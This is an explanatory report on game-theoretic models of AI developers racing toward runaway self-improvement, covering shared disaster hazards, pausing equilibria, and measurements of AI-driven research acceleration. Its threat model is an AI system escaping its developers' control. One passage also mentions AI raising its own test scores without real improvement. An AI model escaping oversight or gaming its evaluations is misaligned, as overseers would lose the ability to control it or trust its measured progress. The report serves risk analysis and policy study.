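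The public project's decision to speed up when Celera entered is also consistent with a multi-stage race, in which a firm with one breakthrough left puts in effort of 0.36 if it has no rival and 0.47 if a follower is one breakthrough behind. The case would be stronger evidence against these models if Celera, while behind, had put in more effort than the public project, but we can't tell whether it did from the dates the two sides finished.

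Researchers can learn more from events that change what firms know on a particular date, such as the failed trials in Krieger's drug study. This approach can show how firms respond to news even if outsiders don't know how close the firms thought they were to success. It works less well when the important news is private, such as a breakthrough that a laboratory keeps secret.

Target dates can roughly show how far away a competitor thinks the finish is. The Human Genome Project publicly revised its expectations when it moved its target. But a laboratory may bring a date forward because the work proved easier than expected, because it plans to spend more, or because it wants to discourage a rival. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher would also need the laboratory's budget and its private forecasts from the time.

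## What changes when reaching the threshold could be a disaster for everyone?

In the races described so far, the worst outcome for a competitor is losing. Some people fear that an AI system able to improve itself would escape its developers' control, and that the winner would then suffer as much as everyone else. Economists can model this possibility by adding a *disaster hazard* to the race, which is the chance per unit of time of an event that ends every competitor's gains, whoever caused it.

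### A danger at an unknown distance

Suppose AI becomes disastrous at a certain level of capability, but competitors can find out which level only by crossing it. The chance of disaster per further unit of capability then follows the same formula as the chance of finishing per unit of progress. If the chance of disaster is 5% per unit and the frontier advances by two units a year, the disaster hazard is 10% a year. If the frontier stops, the hazard is zero, because the level already reached has proved safe. An unknown disaster threshold is therefore equivalent to a hazard that arises only while someone advances the frontier, so a follower that is catching up adds no danger.

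As with an unknown finish line, if the competitors' belief about the threshold follows an exponential distribution, the risk per unit stays constant however many units they have survived. If the distribution is uniform, the risk rises as they survive more units, and if it is heavy-tailed, the risk falls.

The equivalence also requires the disaster to happen as soon as someone crosses the threshold. Suppose the hazard is 10% for each year of progress, but harm appears two years after the crossing. A firm that has seen no harm should still think there is an 18% chance that someone has already crossed, and stopping now would not remove that risk.

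### A loss that both firms share

A shared loss restrains rivals less than one might expect. Return to the race between two firms that pay for research continuously, with a prize of 1 and a discount rate of 10%. The first firm to cross the self-improvement threshold wins the prize, but there is a 20% chance that crossing is disastrous. In that case nobody gets the prize, and each firm loses $L$. On average, the firm that crosses receives $W = 0.8 - 0.2L$ and the other receives $B = -0.2L$. The effort formula for two firms then gives:

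| Loss to each firm in a disaster | Effort of a firm with no rival | Effort of each of two rivals | Expected profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.64 |

If the loss is five times the prize, crossing the threshold is worth −0.2 to the firm that does it, so a firm with no rival would not proceed. Two firms that expect each other to race still work at an effort level of 0.44. If its rival will cross anyway, a firm faces the same chance of disaster whether it wins or loses, and winning is worth 0.8 more than losing. The size of the loss affects effort only because each firm would rather suffer it later.

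With a loss of 2, crossing is worth 0.4 to the winner and −0.4 to the loser. The firms together gain nothing, so they would do best to agree not to race. But if one stopped, the other would still want the 0.4, so both stopping is not an equilibrium.

With a loss of 5, both firms stopping is an equilibrium, but a fragile one. If a firm waits while its rival works at effort $k$, it expects to lose $k/(0.1 + k)$. When $k$ is above 0.025, this is more than the 0.2 it would expect to lose by crossing. A firm should therefore stay out only if it thinks its rival has less than about a 2.5% chance of crossing each year. If it expects an effort of 0.05, its best reply is 0.10. The rival's best reply to that is 0.20, and the two efforts keep rising toward 0.44. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the loss exceeds about eight times the prize.

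These calculations assume that the chance of disaster stays at 20% however long the firms wait, and that the firms care only about average payoffs. Directors who thought the disaster might kill them would probably put $L$ far above eight.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

A loss of 2 produces a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each firm does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. A loss of 5 produces a *stag hunt*, in which each firm would rather hold back only if the other does too. To hold back, firms in a prisoner's dilemma need an agreement that someone can enforce, while firms in a stag hunt need only enough confidence in each other.

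Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asked which of these games AI developers are playing. A player that starts a process of self-improvement gains 1, and the process does some expected damage to both players. If both start one, the damage may double, or it may stay the same because self-improvement is either safe for everyone or safe for nobody. The payoffs lead to these outcomes:

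| Expected damage to each player | If a second process doubles the damage | If a second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma: both start, and each loses 0.5 | Both start, and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Stag hunt: either both start or neither does |

When one process does damage of 1.5 and a second doubles it, starting a process hurts a player more than it helps, even if the other player has already started one. But if the second process adds no damage, a player whose rival has started gains the benefit of 1 by starting too.

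Conitzer compares the stag hunt to two neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living there alone. But if one neighbor lights candles, a flammable house would burn down whatever the other does, so the other may as well enjoy candles too. Conitzer finds this equilibrium odd, since not lighting candles seems the natural default. One explanation is habit. The neighbors used to light tiny, harmless candles, and now that only large ones are sold, each still expects the other to light one. AI developers may similarly expect one another to press on because they always have.

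Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, these payoffs produce a prisoner's dilemma when the damage is between about 0.67 and 1, and a stag hunt when it is between 1 and 2. Above 2, neither player starts.

When a second process adds no damage, Conitzer's payoffs never produce a prisoner's dilemma, but the two-firm race produces one when the loss is 2. Only one firm can win the prize in the race, but both pay for research, so a winner-take-all prize can create a prisoner's dilemma even when a second competitor adds nothing to the danger. Conitzer also warns that nobody understands the risks well enough to know which row of such a table applies.

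### When stopping is permanent

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Taken at face value, this answer fits a stag hunt, because a self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma would carry on while the others paused.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and study how such a race might end. Two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed, and a firm that stops can never restart. Throughout the race, each firm earns profits that rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. As with an unknown threshold, the danger comes only from advancing the frontier.

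If one firm has stopped, the other should continue as long as the percentage increase in its profits from another step is larger than the chance of disaster in that step. A step that adds 6% to profits is worth a 4% risk of losing everything, but not an 8% risk.

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped level with it. The two limits usually differ because a firm gains more from pulling ahead of a close rival.

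Neither firm goes past the ceiling, because either can end the race there by stopping. The other sees this and also prefers to stop. If both went on, neither would gain a lead and both would face more danger. Depending on how a lead affects profits, the firms either stop together at the ceiling or at different times before reaching it.

The risk of disaster can be high even within these limits. In an example with parameters from Fudenberg and Koh and time measured in years, another year of progress raises a firm's profits by about 80% when the two firms are level. The disaster hazard starts at 20% a year and rises by half with each year of progress. The lower limit is at 1.9 years, by which time the chance of disaster is 44%, and the ceiling is at 3.5 years, by which time it is 78%. The firms accept such risks because their profits are growing so fast and they lose only those profits in a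 disaster.

The argument for the ceiling depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other stops. If a firm stops and its rival doesn't find out, the rival keeps advancing, takes the firm's customers and continues to endanger both. If detection is slow enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. But in the paper's numerical example, where a race would end in disaster after one year on average, this is an equilibrium only if a firm would take more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival had stopped. With faster detection, the firms go past the ceiling only briefly, while each waits for the other to stop first.

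Distrust between firms does more harm than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may face a "crazy" rival that will never stop. If the chance that the rival is rational is too low, the firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever. When trust is high, they are unlikely to race forever.

In the same numerical example, if detection takes two years on average, a race to disaster is inevitable when each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational. This cutoff is low because disaster would otherwise come so soon. If the hazard were 20% a year instead of 100%, and a year of progress added 15% to a firm's profits and took 10% from its rival's, the cutoff would be 36%.

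Trust between rational firms also doesn't stop a crazy one. If each firm has a 50% chance of being rational, there is at most about a 4% chance that two rational firms would race forever in the original example. But there is a 75% chance that at least one firm is crazy, which makes disaster certain.

Faster detection can make things worse. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational, both can agree to stop immediately if detection takes more than about 28 months. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, each firm is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement fails. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon.

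Much of this depends on the danger ending when development stops. If a powerful system remains dangerous for as long as it exists, a firm can't escape the danger by stopping, so it should compare the growth in its profits with the growth in the hazard. Suppose another step would permanently raise the annual hazard by one percentage point. With a discount rate of 10%, this would cost a firm about 9% of its future profits if the hazard were 1% a year, but only about 3% if it were already 20%. A firm that could raise its profits by 5% would therefore stop if the hazard were 1% but continue if it were 20%. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having "nothing left to lose".

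The ceiling also no longer applies if firms can restart. Threats to resume development could keep a race going past the ceiling, but they could also lead both firms to stop earlier.

### When firms can slow down and speed up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can pause, resume and change speed at any time. They can race at full speed or pace, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly. Research and better institutions steadily improve safety, but more slowly than the firms can develop AI. Disaster is possible only when the most capable system exceeds the level that society can handle safely. The risk then continues, even during a pause, until safety catches up.

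Suppose a year at full speed adds 20% to a firm's profits and takes 10% from its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount the future at 15% a year. If only one firm slows to the safe pace, it gives up ten percentage points of profit growth a year. If both slow down, each gives up only five, because its slower rival takes less from its profits. When the hazard is the same at any distance above the safe level, these two figures divide the possible hazards into three regions. The table gives the value of each strategy per dollar of current annual profit, for firms that start level with each other and with safety.

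| Annual hazard above the safe level | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Strategies that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $12.50 | $10 | Racing |
| 8% | $7.70 | $10 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | $5.90 | $10 | Pacing |

At a 3% risk of disaster, both firms prefer to race. At 8%, they would rather both slow down, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. At 12%, a leader will slow down for a while even if it expects its rival to race throughout.

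"Low risk" here means low compared with the growth in profits. A hazard of 3% a year adds up to a 26% chance of disaster over ten years, which the public might find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would be more willing to pace if they counted losses to society as well as their own.

Firms may also wait too long to slow down. Suppose the two firms are level, the hazard is 8%, and both are already above the safe level. Pausing until safety catches up is better for them than racing only if the pause would last less than about 2.3 years. If safety is further behind, even firms that follow the pacing strategy race, because by pausing they would give up too much growth and be exposed to the hazard for too long.

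Firms can also hide what they have developed. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a firm's new systems only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. In this example, pacing can survive a delay of up to about one year with a hazard of 5.5%, two years with 6%, and eight years with 8%. At or above 10%, pacing can survive any delay, because a firm would not want to race even if it could do so unseen. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the delay.

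In this version of the model, a hidden system produces neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. That assumption is questionable for self-improvement, since a developer could cross the threshold with a system it uses only for its own research. Secret racing would then endanger both firms before the rival had anything to observe.

### How much faster do laboratories go when they compete?

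The models by Fudenberg and Koh show when racing is an equilibrium, but not how fast actual AI developers would go. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate that speed for three laboratories during a "takeoff". The takeoff starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine-learning research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

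Each of the three laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The earlier it finishes relative to its rivals, the better its chance of a commercial prize. If any laboratory causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything. Safety research continues throughout, and each year of it reduces the danger of every later stage by about 64%. Delay is valuable because it lets the laboratories learn more about safety before they reach the most dangerous stages.

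In Gan's main calibration, the racing laboratories use half of their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they use 0.06%, finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The racing laboratories go faster because they are competing for the prize and because each considers only the danger to itself, even though speeding up endangers all three. This second reason is called the *hazard externality*. Without the contest, the laboratories would spend 0.33% on capability research and have a 12% chance of catastrophe, compared with 3.1% and 33% without the externality.

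Neither cause alone would make them race at anything like the original speed. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the damage it might do will take three times as much risk for the same improvement in its chance of winning. The contest's share of the blame therefore depends on which cause Gan removes first:

| | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance of catastrophe when racing |
|---|---|---|
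| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the difference due to the contest, if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| Part due to the contest, if Gan removes it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

When racing is less dangerous, the externality is therefore the larger cause on average. The common rule is also less drastic, and Gan's formulas imply that the laboratories would finish in about 48 months.

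If only one laboratory adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve. More safety research also helps less than it might. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%, because the racing laboratories would respond by using 75% for capability research. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed.

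More surprisingly, complete openness would slow the laboratories to the pace of the common rule. If each laboratory published every capability finding immediately, its research would bring them all to the threshold sooner, and none could get ahead. A laboratory that did more research would gain only a third of the benefit of speeding up the industry, and it already bears a third of the danger, so it would weigh the two as the industry as a whole would.

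Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, so they still compete to some extent. Foreign rivals could also use the findings. The hazard in the model is loss of control over AI, so the result does not account for harm people might do with published methods.

In the comparison between 18 and 69 months, the 18 months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then chooses how strongly the prize depends on speed to make this an equilibrium. The model therefore can't show that the contest makes laboratories race this fast, only how strong the contest would have to be to do so.

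The calibration also fails for some plausible inputs. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or has less than about a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, no strength of contest makes the assumed research share an equilibrium. Surveys of AI researchers put the median estimated chance of catastrophe at 5–10%, although those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff.

The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months, whatever the laboratories do. By the end of the slow takeoff, the laboratories would have about 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start, so they could finish while using 0.06% of it for capability research. Investors might not pay for such growth if the laboratories had almost stopped improving their AI, and then reaching the threshold under the common rule would take much longer.

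The benefit of waiting depends just as heavily on the assumption that safety research keeps working. Without that assumption, delay would only expose the laboratories to danger for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Gan also assumes that each laboratory chooses its research share only once, so none can respond when a rival pulls ahead.

### When nobody knows how dangerous it is

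Fudenberg and Koh and Gan assume that firms know the disaster hazard at every level of capability. In the model of permanent stopping, the hazard also never falls as the frontier advances. This rules out a firm that becomes less worried after each step that doesn't cause a disaster.

Suppose a firm's rival has stopped for good. The firm's profits are $1 billion a year and would grow by 4% with each further year of development, and it discounts the future at 10% a year. If it knows that development carries a disaster hazard of 5% a year, it should stop, because its future profits are worth $10 billion if it stops and $9.1 billion if it continues forever.

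Now suppose the firm thinks it equally likely that there is no danger and that the hazard is 10% a year. The average is still 5%, so the next year of development is not worth the risk by itself. But if nothing goes wrong, the firm's estimate of the hazard falls below 4% after about four years and to 2.7% after ten. Taking this into account, the firm values continuing forever at $11.5 billion. It should therefore never stop, even though there is a 50% chance that this will end in disaster.

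The argument that firms stop at a ceiling fails in this example, because a firm whose rival has stopped would carry on. Firms can therefore take more risks when they are unsure whether a danger exists than when they face a known danger with the same average hazard.

The same argument holds only if the firms agree about the danger. Suppose the next step would add 5% to profits and has a 6% chance of causing a disaster, but each firm's estimate of that chance is equally likely to be 4% or 8%. A single firm would take the step half the time. If five firms make independent estimates, there is a 97% chance that at least one will think the step worthwhile. Because the disaster would affect all five, the most optimistic firm in effect decides whether they all face the risk.

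A firm might also be able to study the danger without advancing. In the example with an even chance of no danger, suppose a two-year pause would show whether the danger was real, and the firm would then continue only if development was safe. This plan is worth $12.7 billion, more than either stopping or continuing immediately, and it removes the risk of disaster. Even an eight-year pause would be slightly better than continuing without one. But these figures assume that the firm's rival has already stopped. If the rival kept advancing, it could cause the disaster before the study was finished.

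## What do AI developers know about their distance from runaway self-improvement?

By December 2026, AI developers knew fairly well how much research work they were giving to AI systems, but much less about how much this sped up AI progress. They knew even less about how far they were from the self-improvement threshold, where progress would keep accelerating even if staff and computing power stopped growing.

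Much of the public discussion is about automating AI research, which is different from crossing the threshold for runaway self-improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean AI research that needs no human intervention. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term because people use it in so many ways. In their model, a laboratory could cross the threshold while people still did some of the work.

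### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They trace a gain in capability around the loop to calculate how much further gain it produces.

Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Its models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. At that rate, ten more points would make research 2.4 times as productive. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research staff and computing power also tripled, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 2.4 times as much research eventually makes algorithms 2.4 times as efficient. Judging by past models, that efficiency gain would add another 5.6 points.

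Those 5.6 points lead to about 3.2 more, and so on. Each gain is 0.56 times the one before, so the total approaches 23 points and the acceleration does not sustain itself. It would if this ratio, which measures the strength of the loop, were above 1. That would require each ECI point to raise research productivity by about 15%, compared with about 9% in the calculation.

The inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high, and they cite a survey of technical workers that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They take the tripling of algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study but also list a newer estimate of tenfold growth a year. Changing only these two numbers gives the following strengths:

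| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | AI makes researchers twice as productive | AI makes researchers four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Tenfold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

With the higher figure for both, the loop is already past the threshold. The calculation also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing power. In a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

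A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. If growing staff and computing power would add ten points a year by themselves, a loop strength of 0.5 eventually raises this to 20, and a strength of 0.9 raises it to 100. So a developer whose progress doubles can't conclude from this alone that it has crossed the threshold.

### Why a crossing could go unnoticed

Burtsev describes the same balance with a reproduction number, much like the number of new infections that each case causes in an epidemic:

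$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much an extra unit of AI capability could raise research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and $\sigma$ is how much harder the same unit makes further progress. If a unit could raise productivity by 20%, half of that gain survives, and research becomes 12% harder, then $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.83, so each gain produces a smaller one.

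In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research doesn't change $\mathcal{R}$, because it speeds up both the gains and the depletion of easy ideas by the same factor. A rich developer below the threshold can therefore progress faster than a poorer one above it.

The time between one system and the next also limits how fast the feedback can grow. If $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.1 and an improvement takes six months to start helping with its successor, a small extra gain grows by at most 10% every six months and takes at least 3.6 years to double. A developer could easily mistake such slow growth for ordinary progress.

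Several laboratories might also cross the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 units from every unit of improvement at the other, by reading its papers or using its products. If both improve by one unit, each later gains 1.1 units, and each round of gains is larger than the last. Neither laboratory could discover this by studying only its own research.

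Burtsev has no estimates for these quantities, so the paper's scenarios are illustrations. In one of them, $\mathcal{R}$ rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AI reaches human-level generality, but this still shortens the time to reach it from 24 years to 13.

### What could weaken the loop

AI may be much better at some parts of research than others. Suppose a developer uses half its training compute on each of two steps, and AI learns to make one of them ten times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 100 units to 55, and it would fall only to 50 even if that step needed no compute at all. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI also starts to improve the other step.

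The easy improvements may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. Such limits might show up in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reported that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that AI agents had contributed little. METR estimated that each one-percent speedup took people about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

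A shortage of computing power could limit the benefit of new algorithms as well as hold back experiments. Some past algorithms helped mainly because models were growing, so future ones might be of little use to a developer whose computing power had stopped growing. Local opposition to data centers can slow growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects that their developers canceled for this reason in the first three months of 2026.

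A self-improvement loop might also sustain itself only in work whose answers are easy to check, such as code and mathematics. AI could then rapidly get better at raising its own test scores without getting much better at judging which research is worth doing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labor.

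eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

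Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this increase makes each researcher more than twice as productive, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its research its AI model Claude leads, but it is hard to tell from that share how much faster the research is going. AI could lead half of the projects and barely change the pace if the other half were a bottleneck.

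Anthropic's more direct test is whether AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this point. It then gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim from inside the company.

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80%.

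The estimate depends on how METR analyzed the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and had no confidence in the conclusion.

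Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already passed its own line for "dramatic acceleration". That line is a speed, whereas the self-improvement threshold depends on whether speed keeps rising by itself. If feedback was negligible before October 2025 and the pace has since settled, a doubling of the pace implies a loop strength of 0.5, and METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times implies 0.23 to 0.67. But one year is too short to know whether the pace has settled, because a doubling in the first year could come from either a loop stronger than 1 or a one-off jump in productivity that soon fades.

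The staff polls are even harder to interpret. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity really doubled, that would meet Cunningham and colleagues' condition as long as the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points better. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual output doesn't measure the company's pace. In May, it had similarly found that a staff survey did little to support Anthropic's February conclusions about automated research (METR, 2026).

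Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic is therefore unsure of the exact speedup even with all of its own data.

Outsiders have much less evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Rivals also lack information about unreleased models. When METR added Anthropic's unreleased models to the data, it estimated 1.9, compared with the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

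Some older tests are also at or near the limit of what they can measure. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce published research from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale 15 months later. METR measures how long a task AI can complete, in human working time. Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, which is near the limit of what METR can measure without new tasks. Neither test can now measure much further progress, and neither was designed to measure how much AI speeds up research.

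### How far apart are the forecasts?

People who follow the subject closely give very different dates, partly because they are forecasting different events. The table includes two forecasts cited by Cunningham and colleagues, one cited by Burtsev, and a rough extrapolation from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's report.

| Who, and when | Event | Forecast |
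|---|---|---|
| thezvi, November 2026 | Full RSI | Possibly less than a year away, if the trend continues |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Company target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Participants in a METR study, August 2025 | Growth in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, triples by 2029 | 20% (median expert), 8% (median superforecaster) |
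| 205 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Median of 2050; quartiles of 2039 and 2065 |

Clark's forecast implies a hazard rate of about 35% a year. The panel's dates, counted from 2026, imply an average of about 2% a year until 2039, 4% from 2039 to 2050, and 5% from 2050 to 2065. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives.

Recent forecasts have tended to be too cautious. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's finding was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. A few months of faster progress are a reason to take the earlier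 dates more seriously, though they don't show that the trend will continue.

Someone who can't tell which of these views is right should spread their probability widely across a threshold that is close, one that is decades away, and none at all. Suppose a developer gives equal weight to a hazard of 35% a year, a hazard of 2% a year, and no threshold. Its average estimate of the hazard is 12% a year. After three years without a crossing, this should fall to 6%, and the probability of no threshold should rise from 33% to 44%.

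That calculation assumes the three years were uneventful. If a developer's research inputs keep tripling, its chance per year of crossing the threshold may rise instead, as in the earlier log-uniform example. The developer can also learn from its progress before it crosses the threshold. If each new model speeds up research by more than the last, the developer should consider a nearby threshold more likely than it did before.

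### Which assumptions fit?

No single race model describes AI developers well, partly because most models assume that a winner knows when it has won. But some assumptions fit the facts better than others.

| Question | What the evidence suggests | Closest assumption in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Does past work count? | Yes. Developers keep their better algorithms, and their AI tools speed up later research. | A knowledge stock that makes present effort more effective, which gives a leader a reason to keep working |
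| Is the threshold common to all? | Partly. Feedback depends on how each laboratory does research, but all need data and computing power, and they learn from one another. | Something between a common finish line and separate ones, so one laboratory's failure to accelerate tells the others only a little |
| Do rivals see each other's progress? | They see released models, but not unreleased ones or most of the reasons for a speedup. | Hidden progress, with news that arrives late |
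| How fast do inputs grow? | Staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year in 2023–2025, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold. Power, money or local opposition could slow this. | Research that triples every year, for as long as that lasts |
| May there be no threshold at all? | Yes. Feedback may stay too weak, or strengthen only for a while. | An unknown hazard rate that could be zero, or an unknown finish line with no firm upper limit |

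## Does not knowing how close self-improvement is make AI developers race harder?

Suppose the directors of an AI company were sure a year ago that the self-improvement threshold was decades away. Now they think it could be decades away or could be next year. They are less certain, but they also expect the threshold sooner on average. If they spend more on research this year, the earlier expected date might be the whole reason. To isolate the effect of uncertainty, an economist has to compare developers who have the same average estimate but differ in how sure of it they are.

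### News that the threshold is close

In the memoryless race between two firms, an effort of $h$ gave a hazard rate of $h$. Suppose it now gives $\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is how easy the firms think the discovery is. The prize is still 1, the discount rate is 10% and effort costs $h^2/2$. An extra unit of effort now brings success at a rate $\lambda$, so each firm works until $h = \lambda(1 - V)$. If both firms choose the same effort, this gives

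$$h = \frac{(\lambda^2 - r) + \sqrt{(\lambda^2 - r)^2 + 6\lambda^2 r}}{3\lambda}$$

| Perceived ease, λ | Effort of a firm with no rival | Effort of each of two rivals | Expected wait with two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 52 years |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 32 months |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 9 months |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 2 months |

News that the discovery is easier makes every firm work harder, but it has far more effect on a firm with a rival. As $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 2, a firm with no rival raises its effort by about 40%, while each of two rivals more than triples its effort. A firm with no rival can take its time over an easy discovery, but a firm with a rival can't, because the discovery is easy for the rival too. When the discovery is very hard, having a rival has almost no effect on how hard a firm works, since neither firm is likely to win for decades.

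A forecast that self-improvement is close should therefore speed up a crowded industry much more than a single developer. The example probably exaggerates how quickly this would happen, because each firm's spending jumps at once from $242 million to $910 million a year when $\lambda$ doubles from 1 to 2. AI developers need chips, data centers and electricity, which take time to supply, so good news might at first raise the price of chips more than the amount of research.

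### The same average, but less certainty

The effect of uncertainty is easiest to see without discounting. Two firms that know the discovery is possible each expect a profit of 1/3, however easy it is, because each has an even chance of the prize and expects to spend 1/6 on research. Success is therefore worth an extra 2/3 to a firm, and each firm's effort is two-thirds of $\lambda$. If the firms don't know $\lambda$ but can see each other's work and results, each firm's effort is two-thirds of their current average estimate of $\lambda$, as in Hussain's model of a discovery that may be impossible.

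At the start, then, only the average value of $\lambda$ matters. Firms that are sure $\lambda$ is 1 work exactly as hard as firms that think it is equally likely to be 2 or zero. Their efforts differ later, as a lack of success lowers the uncertain firms' estimate. The last row of the next table adds an unknown finish line. In that case, the firms build on each other's results, and the total research they need is equally likely to be any amount up to one year's work at an effort of 1.

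| What the firms believe | Effort at the start | Effort after three months without a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| λ is certainly 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
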